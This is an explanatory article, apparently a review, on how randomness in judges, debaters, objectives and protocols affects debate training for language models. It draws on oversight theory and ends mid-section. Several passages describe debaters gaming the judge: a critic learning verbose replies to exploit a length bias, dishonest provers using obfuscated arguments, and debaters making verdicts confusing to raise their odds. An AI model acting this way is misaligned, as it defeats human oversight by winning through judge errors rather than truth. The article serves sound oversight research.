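# Randomness in debate training for language models: whether it belongs in the judge or the debaters

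## How debate training works and where chance can enter it

Debate training is a form of reinforcement learning in which two language models argue over an answer in front of a judge, and each model earns reward when the judge sides with it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The judge is usually a weaker language model, sometimes a person. It is normally frozen, meaning that training changes only the debaters. The method is meant for questions whose answers people cannot reliably check on their own.

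Almost every part of debate training involves chance. The judge may rule differently on the same debate twice, the debaters sample their words at random, and designers can add more randomness on purpose. Where they add it affects whether training converges, how easily a new opponent could beat the trained models, and how informative a verdict is about the truth.

### The 2018 proposal

Debate training goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which started from a limit on human feedback. People can often check work that they could not have produced, but some work is too hard to check because its flaws are too subtle to notice unaided. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but the person must then judge that objection, which may have a flaw of its own, and so on. A debate follows one such line of objections until it reaches a claim small enough for the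 judge to settle.

Counting prime numbers is a clear example of debate. One agent states how many primes lie below a very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent names that half. The first agent then splits that half in the same way, and the two continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality.

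In the general game, both agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. They hoped that, if it is true, both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play (a model training against itself) can find that behaviour and stay near it.

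*AI safety via debate* (2018) cites no theory that guarantees training will settle on honesty. Both agents could learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because neither is lying, and then one could go back to lying and win for a while. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Amodei and Irving added that human judges might be too biased to judge debates well.

### One training step

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of debate training that runs on current language models. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the reward. A single model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both debaters under different prompts, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the judge.

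A training step begins with a competition-style mathematics question. One debater, the proposer, reasons in private and then writes out a solution. The other, the critic, sees the question and the written solution and argues against it within a word limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues run the judge eight times on the same debate and call the share of votes for the proposer r. The proposer receives r and the critic receives 1 − r, so a six-to-two vote for the proposer gives them 0.75 and 0.25 respectively. These rewards sum to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing what either debater should do.

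An update needs several attempts to compare. For each question the procedure picks one turn at random, the solution or the critique, holds fixed whatever came before it, and samples several versions of that turn. Each version then gets its own verdict. Kenton and colleagues use a proprietary algorithm for the update itself. A common public method, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) write out in *Rate or Fate?*, converts each reward into an "advantage" relative to its group:

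A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive A and lowers the rest. Suppose four solutions to one question earn 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation about 0.40, so their advantages are roughly 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The calculation doesn't use whether any of the solutions was right, so correctness can influence the debaters only through the judge.

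### Five places for randomness

Chance is easiest to see in the verdict. A language-model judge samples its words, so eight runs on the same debate can split six to two. Setting the judge's sampling temperature (which controls how random its word choice is) to zero does not fully eliminate the variation. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge with a fixed version and zero temperature still gave varying verdicts.

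The debaters also sample their words, and the update depends on that sampling. If all four solutions in the example had been identical, a perfectly consistent judge would have given them equal rewards, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. An inconsistent judge would still have given them different rewards, but only by chance.

Designers can also write randomness into the training objective. Instead of maximising reward alone, a debater may maximise

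reward + τ × entropy − β × (distance from a reference model)

Entropy measures how widely a player spreads its choices, so the τ term, an entropy bonus, rewards the player for staying unpredictable. The β term penalizes the player for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started as, and so tends to preserve whatever variety that model had. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used a penalty like the β term on a debater that breaks claims into parts while its opponent estimates how likely each part is to be true.

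A fourth kind of randomness belongs to the learning rule. Players who keep adapting to each other can chase each other in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a habit of playing rock invites paper and paper invites scissors. A payoff perturbation is a term that designers add to the players' payoffs during learning so that their strategies settle instead. Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, add the following to the payoff of each action a:

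(μ / π(a)) × (ref(a) − π(a))

where π(a) is the current probability of the action, ref(a) its probability under some fixed reference strategy, and μ the strength of the perturbation. An action that has become rarer than the reference gets a bonus, which grows steeply as the action nears extinction, and an action that has become too common pays a charge. An entropy bonus can do much the same work, so the line between objective and learning rule is thin. The difference lies mostly in what the designer wants, which is variety in one case and an end to the cycling in the other.

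Finally, the protocol itself can include random choices. In the prime-counting debate, the opponent chooses which half to examine, but a protocol could pick the half at random. It could also randomise who speaks first. Irving and colleagues worried that speaking order might favour one side, and suggested simultaneous statements or a second debate with the order reversed. Randomising the order takes less computation than a second debate, but it evens out any advantage only over many debates, and each single debate remains uneven. Kenton and colleagues note that some earlier experiments assigned debaters to defend the wrong answer half the time. Their own training step also chooses a turn at random, but this determines which player the update trains and doesn't change the rules of the debate.

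### Three measures of success

Suppose a proposer's word limit lets it justify only one of two steps properly, and a critic has room to attack only one. The critic wins if it attacks the poorly justified step and loses otherwise. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. An opponent can beat any predictable choice, so the best either player can do is pick a step at random with equal odds. In game theory, this is a mixed strategy, meaning one that picks among actions with fixed probabilities. When both players do this, their strategies form an equilibrium, which means neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

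Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from that point. Write v₁ and v₂ for the players' expected payoffs under strategies π₁ and π₂. In a two-player zero-sum game, Abe and colleagues define

exploitability(π₁, π₂) = max over π₁′ of v₁(π₁′, π₂) + max over π₂′ of v₂(π₁, π₂′)

Each term is what a player would earn by switching to its best reply while the other player's strategy stays fixed. The players' current payoffs cancel, so the sum equals their combined gain from switching, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. Suppose the proposer leaves the first step thin 70 per cent of the time and the critic attacks each step equally often. The proposer can earn at most 0 against this critic. The critic could earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by always attacking the first step, so the exploitability is 0.4.

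Researchers cannot search through every possible opponent for a language model, so they try some opponents and obtain a lower bound. Kenton and colleagues paired proposers with critics saved slightly earlier or later in the same run. They did this because both sides may still be changing in step with each other even when the win rate in self-play is steady.

In many standard learning methods, the players' average strategy over the whole of training approaches equilibrium while their current strategies keep cycling. In the two-step game, the proposer might lean towards the first step, then the second, then back again, with the critic always a little behind. The average comes out even, but at almost every moment at least one player is exploitable. Last-iterate convergence is a stronger property, in which the current strategies themselves converge. It matters for neural networks because a developer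 ends a run with the last version, and it is unclear how to average strategies that networks represent, as Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path*.

The remaining measure, discriminating power (J), is the judge's rate of accepting correct answers minus its rate of accepting wrong ones. Rad and colleagues use the same quantity, known in statistics as Youden's index, for any imperfect source of reward. A judge that accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones has J = 0.5. A perfect judge has J = 1, and a judge with a negative J accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. A judge that accepts every answer has J = 0, even if its accuracy is 90 per cent because nine in ten of the answers are correct.

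Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the others. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, model competitive debate as "cheap talk", a game in which sending a message does not directly affect anyone's payoff. A debater's payoff depends on the verdict, not on the truth. The game therefore always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages give the judge no new information about the right answer. Training that ended there would have settled with zero exploitability, but the judge would do no better than without debate.

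This is a worst-case result. Chen and colleagues accept that informative equilibria also exist and that some experiments seem to have reached them. Their model also lets a debater send any message, true or false, without penalty, whereas the 2018 proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend. How worrying the result is depends on how much harder lies are to defend with real arguments and real judges.

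The measures can give different results in other cases too. With a fixed perturbation, the method of Abe and colleagues settles near equilibrium, at a point where exploitability can be as high as 2μ. Guan and Hou reported a collapse into uninformative equilibria, but their small models barely moved from where they started and earned rewards around or below zero, so they may instead have failed to learn. A critic can also be informative while far from equilibrium. Early in the runs of Kenton and colleagues, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Such concessions help the judge, but a critic that never conceded would have won more often, and the critic rarely conceded later in training.

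### Random error and systematic error

Judges make two kinds of mistake, and debaters respond to them differently. One kind, verdict noise, is chance variation in the verdict on the same debate. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured something very close to this by having two OpenAI models compare the same pair of responses fifty times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts differed from the most common one. The responses were deliberately close in quality, so pairs with a clearer winner would probably produce less noise.

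A systematic error depends on some property of the argument, so it recurs whenever that property does. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic's replies grow longer until it won on almost every question. The judge was biased towards verbose arguments, and the critic had learned to exploit that bias. Raising one's reward by triggering systematic errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) says that preventing it "remains an open challenge".

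Repeating the verdict reduces only noise. Let p be the probability that the judge sides with the critic in a given debate. The average of n independent verdicts has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose the proposer is right but a long-winded critique has pushed p up to 0.8. One verdict has a standard deviation of 0.4, and the average of eight has one of about 0.14. The extra verdicts give a more precise estimate of 0.8 but don't correct the judge's error. A majority vote of nine makes things worse, because it would favour the critic about 98 per cent of the time.

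Irving and colleagues proposed majority votes to counter biased judges, but they meant votes among different people, whose biases may partly cancel. Biases cancel less among different language models than one might hope. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the models' votes are not independent.

The difference between random and systematic judging errors grows over training. A lucky verdict pushes one update in the wrong direction, but over many debates these pushes tend to cancel because no style of argument is more likely to get lucky verdicts than another, whereas a bias towards length consistently pushes updates towards longer arguments, so its effect accumulates.

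An argument can make verdicts random and still give one debater a systematic advantage. A critic with a 10 per cent chance of winning might write something so baffling that the judge can only guess, which raises its chance to 50 per cent. Each verdict would then look like noise, but the increase in the critic's chance of winning is systematic, and training will reinforce whatever caused it. Irving and colleagues anticipated this incentive, noting that when only winning counts, a player who is behind gains by making the outcome more uncertain.

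## Proofs about who needs to flip coins

Researchers in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time and memory they take to solve, proved theorems about debates decades before anyone trained a language model to argue. These theorems establish which problems a judge with little computing power can decide correctly after hearing players with far more. Researchers have varied who flips coins, so the theorems show what randomness adds when everyone plays as well as possible.

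A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the question. Theorists treat this as a rough stand-in for "feasible", and the judge usually has only polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a proof that such a judge can check. For example, NP includes the question of whether three colours are enough for a map, because the judge can check a finished colouring. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is far larger.

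### A single prover needs an unpredictable judge

Suppose one player, the prover, tries to convince a judge who flips no coins. The prover can work out every question the judge will ask, so it could instead write down the whole conversation in advance. The judge would then only be checking a written proof, so it can settle only problems in NP.

A judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by asking a prover random questions. Adi Shamir proved this result, known as IP = PSPACE (IP stands for interactive proofs), in 1992, building on work by Carsten Lund and others. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* explains that a prover with a true claim can make the judge accept every time, while a prover with a false claim succeeds at most half the time, whatever strategy it uses. Repeating the process 20 times independently reduces the chance that the judge accepts a false claim every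 time to less than one in a million.

The proof turns the disputed computation into algebra. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the prover states a false polynomial and the judge then tests it at a point chosen at random from p possibilities, the judge fails to detect the error with probability at most d/p. The prover must state the polynomial before learning the point, because otherwise it could choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one there.

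### An opponent can replace the coins

With two opposed debaters, nobody has to flip a coin. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed in 1981 that a deterministic judge who reads the whole debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. The debate runs like the prime-counting one, except that the proposer states what the computer's memory held halfway through the computation and the critic disputes one half of the steps. Each round halves the steps in dispute, so a computation of 2ᵐ steps takes m rounds. Irving and colleagues built their 2018 proposal on this theorem.

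Coin flips and a critic therefore serve much the same purpose, which is to choose where the judge looks. Drucker describes an interactive proof as a debate in which the critic plays completely random strings. But a critic can look for the false step, whereas a random question is likely to expose a lie only if the proof format makes the lie visible almost everywhere.

### What coins save a busy judge

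A judge with two debaters may not need to flip coins, but might still do so to read less of the debate. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to watch more than a few moments of a debate between two candidates. They proved that the voter can still tell with near certainty who won if the candidates use the right format.

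In their theorem, the judge flips O(log n) coins, reads O(1) bits of the debate, and can again settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. O(log n) means at most a constant times the logarithm of n, the length of the question, so doubling that length adds only a fixed number of coins. O(1) means a number that does not grow with n. The error is one-sided, because a proposer with a true claim can always win, while a proposer with a false one wins with at most some fixed probability below one.

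The debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of a message over a long text, so that two different messages produce texts that differ in many places. At the end, the proposer adds a proof that a judge reading everything would have sided with it, or that the critic encoded some move badly. This format lets the judge check the debate by sampling a few bits and testing whether they are consistent. In ordinary prose, a judge who sampled a few sentences could miss the only false one. Drucker later found a shorter format that also spreads out errors. When the claim is false, the critic can force a debate whose text differs in many places from any text that would have won for the proposer.

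Condon and colleagues also point out that letting the debaters randomise would change nothing. Each debater sees everything the other has said, and in such games some deterministic strategy is always as good as any random one. The two-step game in the introduction needed mixed strategies because each player had to choose without knowing the other's choice.

The coins may save the judge little reading. Without them, the judge can rely on the critic to show where to look. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every intermediate result of a computation, and the other names one that doesn't follow. The judge reads that name and three more bits, or log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation with s elementary operations. A deterministic judge can settle any PSPACE problem this way by reading O(log n) bits, which the paper estimates at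 about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. The judge in the 1995 theorem reads a constant number of bits, but that constant could easily be as large as 20.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a randomised judge must still read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits whenever the answer depends on every bit of the question. This doesn't contradict the 1995 theorem, because Condon and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count those it reads from the question. Under this stricter count, randomness barely reduces the number of bits the judge must read.

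### Replacing one debater with noise

A follow-up by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, replaces the critic with a player who picks uniformly at random among the legal moves. It proves that a question has a debate of this kind, with a judge who flips O(log n) coins and reads O(1) bits, if and only if it is in PSPACE. A random critic is therefore as useful as a highly skilled one, even when the judge reads so few bits.

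The theorem lets the designer choose the debate's format, and the proof again relies on algebra and coding to make random objections likely to expose a lie. It doesn't show that random objections would expose a bad argument in English. Only the critic can be random, since the other debater has to know how to defend a true claim. Condon and colleagues used the theorem for a purpose unrelated to oversight, showing that some problems involving chance, such as finding the best possible odds of winning a solitaire version of Mah-Jongg, are as hard to approximate closely as to solve exactly.

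| Who argues | Who flips coins | What the judge reads | What the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prover | Nobody | Everything | NP |
| One prover | The judge, to choose questions | Everything | PSPACE |
| Two debaters | Nobody | Everything | PSPACE |
| One prover, in writing | The judge, O(log n) times | O(1) bits of the proof | NP |
| Two debaters | The judge, O(log n) times | O(1) bits of the debate | PSPACE |
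| A debater and a random player | The random player, and the judge O(log n) times | O(1) bits of the debate | PSPACE |

The fourth row is the PCP theorem, a celebrated result about written proofs that Condon and colleagues extended to debates.

Coins matter more when the judge has little memory. In *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz studied a judge with a fixed amount of memory who reads the debate once from start to finish. Without coins, this judge can settle only very simple patterns, such as whether a string contains an even number of ones. A fixed number of coins raises this to P, the class of all questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. If the critic may also hide its messages from the proposer, the judge reaches PSPACE when all of them are hidden and EXPTIME, the problems solvable in exponential time, when only some are. These results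 guarantee an error rate below one half, but not an arbitrarily small one. Intuitively, coins help because a judge who can't remember everything can pick one thing to track without the debaters knowing which. A judge limited only in time gains no significant advantage from any number of coins.

### One false step among a thousand

How well simple spot checks work depends heavily on where the errors are. If exactly one step in an n-step argument is false and a judge checks k different steps at random, the chance of catching the false step is k/n. With 1,000 steps, ten checks give a 1 per cent chance, and the judge would need 950 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

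Now add a critic who knows which step is false. One check is enough, however long the argument, and naming one step in a thousand takes only ten bits. If the critic finds the false step with probability q and otherwise points at random, a single check succeeds with probability

q + (1 − q)/n

which is close to q when n is large. A critic that can't find the flaw at all is worth exactly one random check.

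Random checks do much better when false steps are common. If a share ε of the steps is false, k independent checks all miss with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. At ε = 0.05, 59 checks have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one false step, whether the argument has a thousand steps or a million. An argument that passes could still contain a few false steps, so passing is reassuring only if a few false steps can't change the conclusion.

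In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove a theorem based on that condition. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the answers it relies on are wrong. A single prover, with no opponent, first commits to all its answers with a cryptographic fingerprint so that it can't change them later. It then proves that the result follows from them, and the judge checks about 1/ε of the answers, chosen at random. But when the result depends on every answer, earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out an efficient method of this kind in general.

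Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that designers could often create robustness by rephrasing a question or taking a majority vote among several people. The vote fails, though, if most of them share a bias.

### When human judgement is itself random

Debate training is meant for tasks where some steps depend on human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a serious flaw. Theorists model the human as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. With an oracle, giving the judge coins to flip is no longer equivalent to adding a critic. IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem both fail when computations can consult an arbitrary oracle, because their proofs rewrite the computation as algebra and the oracle has no formula to rewrite. The debate theorem still holds, because the critic can point to a disputed oracle answer.

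*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) built on this advantage. "Doubly efficient" means the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited time, and the judge needs far less. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, nobody needs to flip coins. The proposer writes out all its work, the critic points to a mistake, and the judge consults a human about that step.

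Real people disagree with each other and with themselves, so the main protocol lets the oracle's answers vary. The task is a plan of T steps, which produces one answer, 0 or 1, at each step. The proposer claims that carrying out the plan would give a final "yes" with probability at least two thirds. At each step:

1. The proposer states the probability that the next answer is 1. It might say that a human rater has a 75 per cent chance of calling a certain study flawed.
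2. The proposer and the critic each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number. If either player picked uniformly at random, the result is uniform too, so neither can steer it alone.
3. The proposer records a 1 if the result is no higher than the stated probability, and a 0 otherwise.
4. The critic may stop the debate if it thinks the proposer has broken the rules, for instance by stating a wrong probability. The judge then puts the disputed question to humans many times and compares their answers with that probability. If the gap is too large the critic wins, and otherwise the proposer does.

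If the critic never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides it.

The randomness in this protocol comes from the human answers, the shared coin and the judge's repeated sampling. Human disagreement doesn't penalise an honest proposer, because the proposer must predict how often people will say "flawed" rather than what the next person will say. The shared coin stops either side from choosing convenient outcomes. Repeated sampling takes human time only at the one disputed step.

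Small errors can still add up over a long plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the plan is K-Lipschitz, which means that shifting the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ shifts the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. Under this assumption, a proposer with a true claim can win with probability at least 3/5, and one with a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5. The discriminating power J of a single debate is therefore at least 0.2. Because each debate is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority over 101 independent debates would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

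The number of human answers grows with K² rather than with the length of the plan, but it can still be very large. With the constants printed in the protocol, detecting an error of one part in 600 when K = 1 takes roughly 20 million answers to the disputed question. These constants suit the proof more than any real use, and a version that the researchers checked by computer has different ones. The method saves human effort only when K is small compared with the square root of T.

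More seriously, the protocol treats whatever humans tend to say as the truth. If 90 per cent of raters misread a certain kind of study in the same way, an honest proposer must predict their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Doubly-efficient debate also requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a human to check every step. A shorter debate would break a claim into parts and examine only one of them, but then a dishonest proposer can choose parts where nobody can find the flaw. Suppose the proposer claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two very large primes. The proposer divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The critic can quickly test whether the number is prime and see that it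 is not, but finding a range that contains a factor would mean factoring the number, which may be infeasible. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it makes q in the formula for spot checks almost zero.

Prover-estimator debate, first circulated in 2025, changes the critic's job from finding a false subclaim to estimating probabilities. In the version described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the prover gives an answer and breaks the main claim into subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each combination of answers is. The prover then says whether the estimator's previous probability for the main claim was too high, too low or about right, and picks a subclaim to break down further. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

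A source of randomness that neither player controls turns the probabilities into payoffs. It draws answers to the subclaims from the estimator's distribution, and the rules determine what those answers imply for the main claim. Suppose the estimator gave the main claim a probability of 0.5, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.9. A prover that said "too low" gains 0.5 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.5 with probability 0.1, an average gain of 0.4 before scaling. The prover may lose on a single draw even when it is right, but on average it gains only by identifying the direction of the estimator's inconsistency. The prover also receives a reward at the start if a draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer.

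This removes the benefit of obfuscation. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it, the estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false, and the prover has no large error to point out.

An estimator can now attack an honest prover's sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part, so the protocol needs arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies removes the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. A chain of q steps that must all be correct has ρ = q, because a single error could be in any step. Long mathematical proofs are therefore less stable.

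Stability also determines how strong the training signal is. If the critic in an ordinary recursive debate picks one of q subclaims at random in each of d rounds, it reaches a single flaw about once in qᵈ debates, or once in 3,125 with five subclaims and five rounds. In prover-estimator debate, the corresponding figure is on the order of ρᵈ, which is 32 for five rounds if ρ = 2.

An early preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version instead uses the overall probability that each subclaim's answer changes, and its theorem covers both honest and dishonest provers. An honest prover earns at least a known amount if its argument is stable and it can answer the subclaims. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator with only moderately more computing power can keep the average payoff low, even when the argument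 is unstable. A correct but unstable argument may therefore lose, which makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe in this model.

### Random checks and systematic error

None of these protocols removes a mistake that people make consistently. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, starts from the premise that avoiding such a mistake requires asking people different questions rather than repeating the same one.

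The post proposes letting the critic overrule some human answers. Before the debate, the critic fixes a rule that marks some questions as untrustworthy, and it may rewrite the answer to any marked question. The rule may mark at most a share ε of all questions, and the judge enforces this limit by drawing questions at random and counting how many are marked. If the players have unlimited ability, the proposer wins exactly when it has an argument that survives errors in an ε-share of the answers.

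Random sampling works here because the judge needs to estimate how common something is, not find one hidden item. The difficulty is choosing which questions to sample from. People might be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer most of a debate into that 1 per cent. Sampling from the questions that debaters actually raise avoids this mismatch, but the designer then has to assume that people are mostly right about those questions, which may be much stranger than the ones they normally meet. A reader also warned in a comment on the post that a critic that knows the topic in advance could use its whole allowance on the few questions that matter.

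### Persuasion games, where coins add nothing

Economists have studied a similar problem with different assumptions. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), a speaker wants a listener to accept a request. Only the speaker knows whether the request is justified, and the speaker can present only a limited amount of evidence, all of which must be true. The listener commits in advance to a rule that sets the probability of accepting the request after each possible statement, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible on average. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that when there are finitely many possible situations, there is always a rule without randomness that does at least as well as any other.

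The proof removes the acceptance probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 one at a time, starting with the lowest. It considers the situations in which that probability is the best a speaker can get. If the request is justified in at least half of them, weighted by their probability, the listener can raise the acceptance probability to the next level without making more mistakes on average. Otherwise, the listener can lower it to zero. Repeating this leaves only acceptance probabilities of 0 and 1.

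Their earlier paper, *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), found that a different kind of randomness often helps. The speaker can say anything, true or false, and the listener may then check one of two facts, choosing at random which one. For example, suppose each fact has the value 1, 2 or 3, and six combinations are equally likely. The speaker's request is justified for (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), but not for (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3). A speaker whose facts are (1, 1) can claim (1, 2), which survives a check of the first fact, or (3, 1), which survives a check of the second.

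If the listener decides in advance which fact to check after each claim, it makes a mistake in at least two of the six cases. Even under the best such rule, two of the three unjustified speakers can find a claim that always passes. If the listener instead flips a coin after hearing the claim, every justified speaker still passes and each unjustified one passes half the time, so the expected number of mistakes falls to 1.5 in six.

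In the 2006 model, the speaker chooses the evidence and cannot lie, so only the verdict is left to randomise. In interactive proofs, the prover can lie, and the judge uses coins to decide where to look. Economists also minimise the average number of mistakes, whereas complexity theorists usually want a guarantee for every question. The two literatures disagree less about the verdict than they seem to, because Glazer and Rubinstein report that randomising the final decision wouldn't help in the 2004 model either. Coins help when they keep a speaker from knowing what the listener will check, but not after the listener has seen the evidence.

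### Optimal players and actual learners

All these results assume players that already play well. The older theorems allow them unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest player must accurately predict human answers to any question that comes up. The estimator in the prover-estimator proof comes from a learning procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run it. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one. Guan and Hou tried training small models on similar incentives, and the training did not find one.

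The theory also assumes a different order of play from most training. It guarantees that the prover answers correctly when the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator then finds a nearly best reply to it. In self-play, both change together, and each learns from the verdicts it happens to receive. A judge that is right in 60 per cent of debates is accurate enough for the theorem, because it can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. But the theorem doesn't establish how many updates a model would need to learn from such verdicts, or whether the two players would settle on stable strategies.

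## What a noisy verdict does to the players' best strategies

The effect of verdict noise on the debaters' best strategies depends on when the noise enters. If chance flips some verdicts after the judge has reached them, the best strategies stay the same. They can change if the noise instead affects how strong each argument seems to the judge before it decides.

### Flipping finished verdicts

Call the verdict before any flip the clean verdict, and let v be the proposer's chance of winning it when two given strategies meet. Suppose that chance turns a clean loss into a win with probability a, and a clean win into a loss with probability b, whatever the debaters wrote. The proposer's overall chance of winning is then

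a(1 − v) + (1 − b)v = a + (1 − a − b)v = a + Jv

Here J = 1 − a − b. It has the same form as the discriminating power in the introduction, but it measures agreement with the clean verdict instead of with the truth.

If the critic's strategy is fixed and two proposer strategies win the clean verdict with probabilities v and v′, flips change the difference between their chances of winning from v − v′ to J(v − v′). When J is positive, the sign of the difference stays the same, and so does the proposer's best reply. The critic wins with probability 1 − a − Jv, so its best replies stay the same too. So the noisy game has exactly the same equilibria as the clean one, but every gain from switching strategy, and therefore exploitability, shrinks to J times its clean value. At J = 0 all strategies earn the same, and if J is negative each debater does best by trying to lose the clean verdict.

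A small game shows this in numbers. The proposer writes either a short answer, which leaves gaps, or a full one, which contains more details that could be wrong. The critic prepares to attack either gaps or details, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. The proposer's chances of winning are:

| | Critic attacks gaps | Critic attacks details |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Full answer | 0.7 | 0.4 |

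If the proposer writes a short answer with probability p, it wins 0.7 − 0.5p of the time against an attack on gaps and 0.4 + 0.4p against an attack on details. These are equal at p = 1/3, where the critic gains nothing by favouring either attack. By the same calculation, the critic's best strategy is to attack gaps 4/9 of the time. The proposer then wins with probability 0.533, which is called the value of the game.

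Suppose 20 per cent of verdicts flip in each direction, so that a = 0.2 and J = 0.6. The four chances become 0.32, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.44. The proposer's two winning rates become 0.62 − 0.3p and 0.44 + 0.24p, which are still equal at p = 1/3. The critic's 4/9 doesn't change either, and the value becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.533 = 0.52. Against a well-prepared critic, a proposer that always wrote short answers would fall 0.333 below the equilibrium winning rate in the clean game but only 0.2 below it in the noisy one. A learner would therefore have the same equilibrium to aim for but a weaker signal to guide it there.

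The strategies stay the same even if the flips favour one player. If 40 per cent of the proposer's wins turned into losses and nothing flipped the other way, J would still be 0.6 and only the value would change, falling to 0.32. But the flip rates must not depend on the arguments. If full answers confused the judge, so that it flipped 40 per cent of its verdicts on them but none on short ones, the proposer would write full answers 10/11 of the time instead of 2/3, because the extra noise would make them safer against a critic that attacks details.

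The condition can barely be relaxed. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, considered every rule that changes each player's payoff in each outcome separately. Tewolde proved that the only such rules that preserve the equilibria of every game multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number and add an amount that may depend on the opponent's choice but not on the player's own.

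This result affects how designers should combine several votes. Averaging them, as Kenton and colleagues do, keeps the expected payoff at v. Paying the whole reward to the winner of a three-vote majority changes it to 3v² − 2v³, which is not a permitted rule. If the chances in the table are for a single vote on each debate, the majority rule raises the proposer's share of short answers from 33 to 35 per cent. The shift is small here, but it comes from the payment rule rather than from any improvement in the debating.

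Flips also matter more when the reward includes a term they don't affect. Kenton and colleagues penalize debaters that exceed the word limit. With J = 0.6, a penalty of 0.1 has as much influence as a penalty of 0.167 would with clean verdicts. An entropy bonus gains weight in the same way.

### Noise in how strong an argument seems

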